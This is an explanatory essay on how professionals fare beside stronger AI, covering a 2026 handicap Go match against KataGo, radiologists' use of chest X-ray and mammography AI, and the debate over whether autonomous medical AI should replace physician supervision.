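In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He began each with a two-stone handicap, a head start that Morse values at about 18 points. *The Third Human–Machine Go Match Begins* (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026) reports that Shin had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. KataGo's third move in the first game was so unusual that Shin felt his preparation was useless, and he lost. He won the second game by 4.5 points, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to Cheon Byung-hyuk's *Shin Jin-seo Surpasses AI with Two Stones* (2026). He won the third by 11.5 points.

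These results were remarkable because professionals with the same handicap lose about 90% of their casual games against FineArt, another strong program, though they have only a minute per move in those games. The match does not show people catching up with AI, given the head start and the time limits. Morse also thinks the organisers had turned down the settings that make KataGo play aggressively when it gives a handicap. Lee's experience is more typical. He told Kim Hyun-dong, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, that he had lost to AI even with two stones, and had barely won when he had unlimited time and the AI had 20 seconds.

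In the second game, Shin benefited from the kind of memorisation that critics dismiss. KataGo started one of the longest and most complicated joseki, which would be very hard for anyone seeing it for the first time, but Shin had learned the correct answers from KataGo itself. The sequence also filled a whole corner of the board, which left the program less room to overcome his head start.

According to Morse, wealthy South Korean fans paid for the match, whose prizes included a car, and they hope to hold one every year against a progressively stronger KataGo. Casual online games between professionals and AI are also popular. The commentator Park Jeong-sang told Michelle Kim that games between two programs are unpopular because spectators cannot follow them and neither side makes the mistakes that allow a comeback. Lee wrote in *8 years later* (2024), on Google's blog, that Go became even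 more popular in Korea after his defeat. Google had an obvious interest in publishing that claim, and enthusiasm for a few famous matches is weak evidence of what an ordinary professional earns.

### Why Go could adjust

Go's audience pays to see people compete, so a stronger program can't replace Shin Jin-seo any more than a motorcycle can replace a sprinter. Go associations can therefore reserve tournaments for people without making anyone worse off. If a hospital reserved diagnosis for doctors when a program was better at it, patients would be worse off. In terms of professional jurisdiction, Go professionals kept their exclusive right to play but lost their authority over what counts as good play.

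It also helped that a game of Go has a score and that AlphaGo met the best players available under rules they already used. The dispute over Microsoft's diagnostic system, by contrast, was about whether the doctors should have had books and colleagues to consult. Individual Go moves are harder to check than results, and professionals largely take KataGo's evaluations on trust, although some are wrong. Volunteers look for positions that KataGo misjudges, typically complicated fights over whether a group of stones will survive, and use them to train it further. This form of systemic oversight is not urgent, because an undiscovered error can at worst lose somebody a game. A player who relies on the program too much also risks only lost games, whereas deskilling in medicine could injure patients.

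Most of the cheerful accounts come from players who stayed in the profession. Shin, who was 16 in the year of Lee's match, says AI gives him a reason to keep improving. Lee was 33 that year, had been a professional for two decades, and was famous for a kind of inventive play that the programs made much less valuable.

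## Radiology: specialists reviewing a system that reads better than most of them

Many radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, now see an AI system's prediction beside the image, whereas Go players may not consult a program during a tournament game. An experiment with 227 radiologists found that on average they did no better with AI predictions, even though one would expect good predictions to usually help.

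### The experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked the radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The study compared their assessments when they had the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI received. For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (fluid, pus or blood where the lung should hold air) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

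Most of the participants (159) read 60 patients' cases each, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read all 60 of their cases under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case so that they would forget the earlier one. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed when the AI's prediction was visible.

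The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues took the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with these specialists, who could all make the same mistake.

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Accuracy here means the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than a patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reader. CheXpert scored 0.85, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings scored 0.88, so the readings added information that the AI's predictions lacked.

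They failed to make use of this. Seeing the predictions moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but brought no significant gain in average accuracy, whereas the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The predictions also slowed them by about 4%, or roughly seven seconds a patient. A likely cause is that somebody has to track down everything a detection program marks and decide which marks are false, as Curtis Langlotz, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America, describes in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

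Radiologists' judgements improved when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed the judgements of those who had been confident that nothing was there. This is odd, because a rational person can ignore extra information, so having it should not make their judgements worse on average.

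### Two errors in using a prediction

To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise an opinion:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence in the AI's prediction + d × radiologist's own log-odds

Odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Taking logarithms allows evidence to be added up. A radiologist who used all the information correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count as evidence only what the prediction adds to what they already know.

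Radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's prediction (b) and 0.88 for their own opinion (d). Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by four. The correct answer is then 50%, but a radiologist using the estimated weights arrives at about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. Few participants seem to have been hostile to the system, even though their behaviour resembles algorithm aversion. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the system inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice.

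Underweighting the AI's advice cannot by itself explain why the AI did harm, because a radiologist who adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, gains less than they should but never ends up worse off.

The harm comes from a different mistake, which is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen. Both have looked at the same X-ray. Imagine a condition that 10% of patients have, and a radiologist who sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%. The AI puts it at 30%. Taken by itself, 30% is well above the average patient's risk and so counts as evidence of disease. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure for X-rays that look this suspicious, 30% is reassuring, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. One who treats the prediction as a fresh, unrelated piece of evidence raises it instead, to about 67% with the estimated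 weights. (The patient is hypothetical, but the pattern appears in the data. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised radiologists' estimates on average, where correct use of the evidence would have lowered them.)

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how this mistake should affect them. In 25.1% of readings, a radiologist making the mistake would still adjust their assessment in the right direction and not too far, and the AI reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points. In 22.5%, the radiologist would adjust in the wrong direction, and the error grew by 4.2 points. In the remaining 52.4%, the radiologist would adjust in the right direction but perhaps too far, and the error grew by 3.2 points. Weighted by how often they occur, these effects almost exactly cancel, which explains why the overall average barely changed.

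Agarwal and colleagues inferred the two mistakes from a fitted model, and other explanations are possible. They tested one, that radiologists revise their estimates only upwards because they fear being sued for a missed finding. That explanation fails because radiologists did revise downwards when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own fitted much worse.

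If the account is right, urging radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire, because their reluctance limits the damage when they misjudge what a prediction adds. They need to learn how the AI's figure usually relates to their own, which is much harder to teach. Of the participants, 48% improved with AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy.

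### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal and colleagues next asked who should decide each case, given how radiologists actually behave: the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing, and counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis, roughly as the participants had.

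Having a radiologist read with the AI's prediction was seldom the best option. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its prediction improved radiologists' readings, but the AI alone was better still and cost nothing. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and did best without seeing its prediction. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. The best division of cases led to fewer costly mistakes than radiologists working alone and saved $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

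The result depends on how badly the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own reading. If they had used the predictions correctly, joint reading would have been the best choice for many more patients. The result also depends on treating one finding at a time. A real chest X-ray may show any of dozens of things, so a hospital that lets the AI decide whether there is airspace opacity still needs somebody to look for the rest, and it loses most of the time saved unless the AI covers those as well. Sorting cases may also change how radiologists read, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, since a radiologist who knows they see only doubtful cases will expect to find more disease.

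### Whether the result holds elsewhere

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a small but statistically reliable loss. Martech Zone, a marketing site, misread this as showing that combinations do worse "than either working alone", but a combination can do worse than the AI and still do better than the person.

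The results depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task, which matters more than the average. When people were better, combining the two beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, highlights an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which the AI alone was 73% accurate, and accuracy fell when people made the final decision. The type of task also mattered, with combinations doing better at creating content than at making decisions. Reading an X-ray with a system that beats most radiologists is a decision task in which the AI is stronger, so Agarwal's result is close to what one would expect from the other experiments.

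People can still add something to a stronger AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems of over 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two make different kinds of mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Doctors whose diagnoses are pooled also don't have to judge how far to trust the AI, a judgement the radiologists got wrong.

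Short experiments may also miss what people learn with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists overrode 30% of the clots the tool flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

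Radiologists in that hospital system may have learned when the tool was right, or they may just as easily have started checking it less carefully (automation bias). Agreement rates don't show which happened. Automation bias is a real danger. In experiments reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Some radiologists overrode half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them, and individuals also varied widely in Agarwal's experiment.

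### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening programmes can also use a strong AI system to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. European programmes normally use two, which is expensive where breast radiologists are scarce. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening in which AI made this decision or to the usual two readers.

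The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scoring 1 to 9, and two read each of those scoring 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the program hid its marks on suspicious areas, and they were told to turn these on only after reading the image themselves. Only radiologists could recall a woman for further tests.

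| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Two large programmes elsewhere had similar results, though neither ran a randomised trial. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in a German study of 463,094 women, and from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark.

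The last row of the table comes from the trial's final analysis. Interval cancers, which a doctor diagnoses after a clear screening and before the next one, are the best available sign of what screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial succeeded in its aim of showing that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is "Fewer missed cancer cases".

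Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. About two thirds of that rise comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer found afterwards. The next screening would presumably have found many of the 76 at a more advanced stage. Some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had no more of the least aggressive pre-invasive cancers, which is encouraging, but as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

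The trial's design may explain why AI helped here when it did not help the chest radiologists. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists slower to suspect cancer in low-risk mammograms and look harder at high-risk ones. Radiologists also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's marks, which were hidden until the end. These explanations are reasonable, but the trial introduced the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The systems, images and diseases also differed between the two settings.

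The trial also did not test whether the AI would have done better alone. The radiologists often disagreed with it. They were instructed to recall women whose mammograms the program flagged as extra high risk, unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 flagged. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists must keep the final decision to hold down false alarms. The figures support this for a program with such a low threshold for flagging. A stricter threshold would also have reduced false alarms, though it would have missed more cancers, and nobody compared the two approaches.

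### The forecast that radiologists would be unnecessary

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He compared the profession to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down (Smith, 2025, *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*).

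Ten years later, radiologists are well paid and hard to find. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) contrasts the forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. This is weaker evidence, because those workers are the technicians who take the pictures, and Hinton was not talking about them.

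The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was not far off in predicting how well machines would read images. CheXpert appeared three years later and beat most of Agarwal's participants on the two findings tested. But his advice assumed that reading images better was enough to make the profession unnecessary, and a student who followed it would have given up a very good career.

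Radiologists who spoke to CNN attribute the growth to an ageing population and rising demand for scans. The law also helps. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that the profession is a poor guide to other people's prospects, because patients cannot legally hire anyone else to do the work, a company that automated it would still have to pay a radiologist, and whoever replaced one would probably be sued. Radiologists have kept control of the work even though AI has overtaken them at part of it, but an occupation without a licence could not count on the same protection.

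More scans also do not guarantee more jobs for radiologists. In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, AI let each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans. With a gain that large, employment grows only if the number of scans rises by even more. In Sweden, which has too few breast radiologists, a 44% cut in readings relieves the shortage, but the same cut could mean fewer posts in a country that has enough of them.

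## Medicine: the dispute over whether doctors should supervise better systems

In the Swedish screening trial, the AI could flag a mammogram, but only a radiologist could recall the woman for tests. Medical associations want the same rule throughout medicine, with AI advising and a doctor deciding. In August 2026, four authors argued in the journal *JAMA* that this rule may soon worsen patients' care.

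Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House adviser, wrote the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at Penn, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. The Khoslas have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Neal runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Southwick (2026) reports that Neal has described Curai's founding mission as proving that AI could outperform people at the core cognitive work of medicine.

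The essay's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms licensed doctors at five cognitive tasks: drawing out relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skill.
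3. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who steps in to correct it makes the results worse.
4. Therefore, AI without a supervising doctor will probably be ready to give better care in some workflows, maybe many, by 2030.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that whoever does these tasks best gives the best care. Most of the essay's critics object to that assumption, and some of them accept much of the rest of the argument.

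### Whether AI is better at the five tasks

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) provides the best evidence on diagnosis. It tested OpenAI's o1 models, from late 2024, in six experiments, five of which used written cases. On five cases about how to manage a patient, the model's median score was 89%, while doctors with ordinary references scored 34%. On six diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, but with so few cases that difference could be due to chance. The doctors' scores in both experiments came from earlier studies.

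The sixth experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At three points in each patient's visit, o1 and two senior doctors read the record so far and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from the AI, and could rarely guess. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

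| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, one doctor about 42 and the other about 38. By admission, o1 was only two patients ahead of the better doctor. The comparison used real records, so the result is harder to dismiss than one based on tidy teaching cases. But the doctors specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and neither they nor o1 could see or examine the patients. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that emergency decisions are often more about how urgently to treat someone and where to send them than about the exact diagnosis.

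An average can also hide dangerous mistakes. In another of the experiments, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre, in *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, that the study did not analyse where the model failed, so the model's errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who speak little English. An early version of the study was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), but the published version leaves out the word "superhuman".

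The essay's evidence on choosing tests comes from MAI-DxO, the Microsoft system whose first results drew complaints about the study conditions. One language model plays five doctors, including one who ranks the possible diagnoses, one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. Nori and colleagues describe a hospital patient who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the five roles, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The simulated panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, then confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795. Across all the cases, one setting of the system was about 80% accurate at $2,396 per case, less than the doctors' average of $2,963.

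The simulation made this kind of work easier than it is on a ward. Test results arrived immediately, and no test hurt the patient. A real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser. But the doctors could not look anything up online, because the researchers feared that the doctors would find the published cases. The doctors were also told to complete as many cases as possible, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The October 2026 trial showed that the lack of references explains only part of the gap.

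The evidence on how well AI talks to patients comes mostly from consultations with actors playing patients. In 159 simulated consultations, specialist doctors compared Google's AMIE system with primary care doctors. According to Medical Economics, the specialists judged that AMIE drew out the patient's complaint well in 97% of cases and the primary care doctors in 50%. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for the doctors. The consultations took place by typed chat, which may have held the doctors back because most don't usually talk to patients that way.

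The essay's evidence on chronic disease includes a trial in which real patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. This is an impressive result on a narrow task. The first premise is well supported for diagnosis from written information and less so for the rest.

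### Whether the gap will widen

GPT-4 named the right diagnosis or something very close in 72.9% of 70 published cases, and the newer o1-preview did so in 88.6% of the same cases. On the five management cases, the median score was 42% for GPT-4 and 89% for o1-preview. Both models were out of date by the time the essay appeared, and published studies will probably keep describing systems that their makers have already replaced.

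The evidence that doctors are getting worse is more limited. The essay's example is colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system to point out such growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

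If AI caused the whole fall, then in about one patient in 17, doctors working alone were missing such growths when they would previously have found them. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference. The study also covers only one visual skill over a few months, so it does not show that a doctor who consults a language model gets worse at diagnosis, though that is a reasonable worry.

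Even if deskilling is common, it is a reason to avoid combining doctors with AI, and does not settle which to give up. Naked Capitalism's *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate* (2025), which is hostile to medical AI, cites the same colonoscopy finding to argue that having doctors review AI recommendations may be the worst arrangement. Emanuel would agree, but would drop the review and keep the AI. Deskilling also creates a problem for the essay's proposal. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack disables their computers, but those doctors would need some way to stay in practice.

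### Whether a supervising doctor makes the results worse

The essay's third premise rests partly on the pooled experiments described earlier, in which adding a person to a stronger AI usually lowered accuracy. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding is weaker because it suggests that the doctors' time was wasted, but not that they made the results worse.

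On the six diagnostic cases mentioned above, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. On the five management cases, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone (41% and 42%). The doctors with GPT-4 could ask it for advice while solving a case themselves, so these comparisons did not test supervision, where a doctor receives the AI's answer and decides whether to change it. Some doctors may also have used the tool badly for lack of practice. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, points out that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI.

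Emanuel's explanation is closer to real supervision. He told Southwick that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The arithmetic supports him, because a doctor who caught 40% of such a system's errors would do net harm by wrongly overriding more than about one in 2,500 correct answers. But none of the diagnostic systems in these studies was anywhere near 99.9% accurate. Review could help far more at roughly 80% accuracy, which o1 reached at admission, provided doctors can tell which answers are wrong.

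Doctors are not very good at telling when an AI is wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Half could consult accurate AI suggestions, and they averaged 84.9% for their reasoning. The other half, who were given suggestions with errors planted in three of them, averaged 73.3%. One of the false suggestions cited a test result that did not appear in the case. In an earlier American study of 457 clinicians, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI.

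These results weaken the case for relying on a doctor as the safeguard, but they do not show that autonomous AI is safer. Without a doctor, every planted error would have gone through. The essay's generalisation also applies only to some ways of combining people and AI. In the Max Planck Society's account of pooled diagnoses, mixed groups beat AI alone, and no individual doctor made the final decision. According to epocrates, the essay makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. The chest X-ray experiment showed that whether AI does better depends on which findings and which radiologists are tested.

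### The American Medical Association's answer

In June 2026, before the essay appeared, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, voted to seek laws requiring AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). The policy would still allow doctors to use AI, which 81% said they did in their work in an AMA survey that March.

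On 19 August, days after the essay, the AMA released *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework it had prepared with the Digital Medicine Society. The framework concedes that tasks will move to machines and says it does not aim to preserve every task doctors now perform. It bases the profession's claim on five lasting responsibilities: keeping patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and training the next generation.

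This position is stronger than the claim that doctors diagnose better, because a better diagnostic program would not refute it. A diagnosis does not determine what to do. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose different treatments because one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants a few good months at home. Somebody has to explain the options, find out what the patient cares about, weigh risks that no guideline compares, and take responsibility for the result. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that he did not think performing a diagnostic test was the practice of medicine, which he called "an art".

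Some of the best support for this view comes from Adam Rodman, a senior author on the *Science* study, which helped to show how good the AI is. He and Andrew Parsons argued in October 2026 that doctors must keep responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises their argument that a doctor can weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome. Rodman also doubts that the models can do all of diagnosis. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), he told Narang that he hears hesitation in patients' voices, phones other people and investigates, and that the models are poor at such work.

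The framework is also a typical claim of professional jurisdiction. It has doctors help decide where human oversight "remains essential", which would give the profession a large say in how much of its own work is necessary. The Digital Medicine Society's (2026) agenda for a preparatory meeting in May aimed to identify doctors' "non-delegable responsibilities", which assumes that some exist. That may be right, but the framework offers no evidence that doctors carry out these responsibilities well, or that patients receive much of the human connection it describes. The AMA's companion document, *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era*, acknowledges that too many patients have delayed or limited access to care. For these patients, the alternative to an AI that works without a doctor may be no care at all.

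### Simulated patients and real ones

According to ITHome's *JAMA Paper Says AI Has Surpassed Human Doctors* (2026), Whyte also objected that some of the studies behind the essay were simulations and that others contradicted its conclusion. He pointed to research from February 2026 showing that most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot.

In that study, published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. Robert Wachter, a doctor and the author of a book on AI in healthcare, concluded that patients usually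 do not know which facts matter, so a doctor has to ask.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They object that the participants were not ill and were only passing on somebody else's symptoms. One scenario described the worst headache of the patient's life, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, but the participant told the chatbot about a "bad headache". They say a person who really had that headache would have described it as the worst of their life.

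This is a fair criticism, though sick people also forget things and play them down. It also applies in part to the AMIE study, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite against Oxford's, because its patients were actors working from prepared cases. Who led the conversation may matter more. AMIE's makers built it to take a medical history, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide what to tell a general chatbot. If so, the Oxford result is a serious warning about people using ordinary chatbots at home, but a weaker one about a purpose-built system that asks the questions.

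Their best reply is a study of 461 online visits at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. An AI questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment. A doctor who could view the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and recommended treatment. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%. The AI questioned real patients itself, so Whyte's objection to simulations does not apply.

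Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, discussing what appears to be the same study, points out that the complaints were simple, mostly coughs and urinary problems, and that the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. The AI was also not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. This is not necessarily a fault, since a system that hands uncertain cases to a doctor is safer than one that always answers. But the AI's higher score covers only the cases in which it made a recommendation, and a clinic using it would still need a doctor for one visit in five. The doctors had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, so their lower score may not show how well doctors would do if their job were to check the AI.

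In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the doctor Sumant Ranji warns that improving the processes of care, such as ordering the right test, may not improve outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. This problem would remain even if every study used real patients. In their quality improvement work, hospitals have spent decades measuring processes in the hope of improving outcomes, and have often been disappointed. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI advice improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

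Ranji is right that the missing assumption in the essay's argument needs evidence, and nearly all the studies the essay cites measure processes rather than patients' health. His Kenyan example weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the AI there was advising clinicians. Emanuel could answer that he expects this arrangement to disappoint. If autonomous AI must be shown to improve patients' health before a hospital adopts it, one may ask for similar proof for a doctor's review.

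### Whether AI-only care would be second best

Wachter expects the highest tier of care to be a doctor with AI, and AI on its own to be medicine's "economy class". He accepts the essay's main premise when the AI is given a tidy set of facts, and agrees that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He also thinks AI will eventually learn to assemble those facts from a messy case. But he doubts that diagnosis and choice of treatment are all that patients get from a doctor, or all that they will continue to want.

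He compares the doctor to a hotel doorman. A hotel that thinks a doorman only opens the door may replace him with an automatic door, and then discover that he did other useful things. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman never killed anyone, whereas doctors make about 12 million diagnostic errors a year. They compare supervised AI to a car with a human driver and automatic safety features, which they say still leads to 70% more deaths than a driverless Waymo would.

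The reply misses part of the point, because twelve million errors are a reason either to help doctors or to replace them, and don't show which would be better. The comparison with cars holds only if medical AI has already passed real-world tests comparable to those Waymo's cars have passed on the road. But the doorman analogy also has a weakness, because it lets defenders of doctors appeal to benefits that nobody has yet identified. If doctors do something valuable that studies overlook, patients who lose it should eventually be worse off in ways researchers can detect, such as lower trust or more abandoned treatments.

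Wachter and the essay could also both be right. People usually fly economy class because they cannot afford better, but they arrive just as safely. AI-only care might make fewer mistakes and still be the cheaper tier, if people with money prefer to have a doctor in the room. Richer patients would then be paying for attention, and perhaps accepting a slightly higher risk of a wrong diagnosis to get it.

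### What better evidence could settle

Part of this dispute is about facts that a trial could test. Patients with a common complaint could be randomly assigned to an AI alone, a doctor alone, or a doctor who reviews the AI's decision, and researchers could compare their health, their satisfaction and the number of dangerous misses. If the AI alone did best, Ranji would have the evidence he asks for, and so would the cardiologist Eric Topol, who called the essay's claim unproven. If the reviewing doctor did best, the essay's central prediction would be wrong for that complaint. Such trials are rare, which Emanuel attributes to liability, regulation and payment rules that assume a doctor is in charge. Evidence for removing the doctor is hard to collect until somebody permits AI to treat patients without one, a problem that Utah and the US Food and Drug Administration have begun to address.

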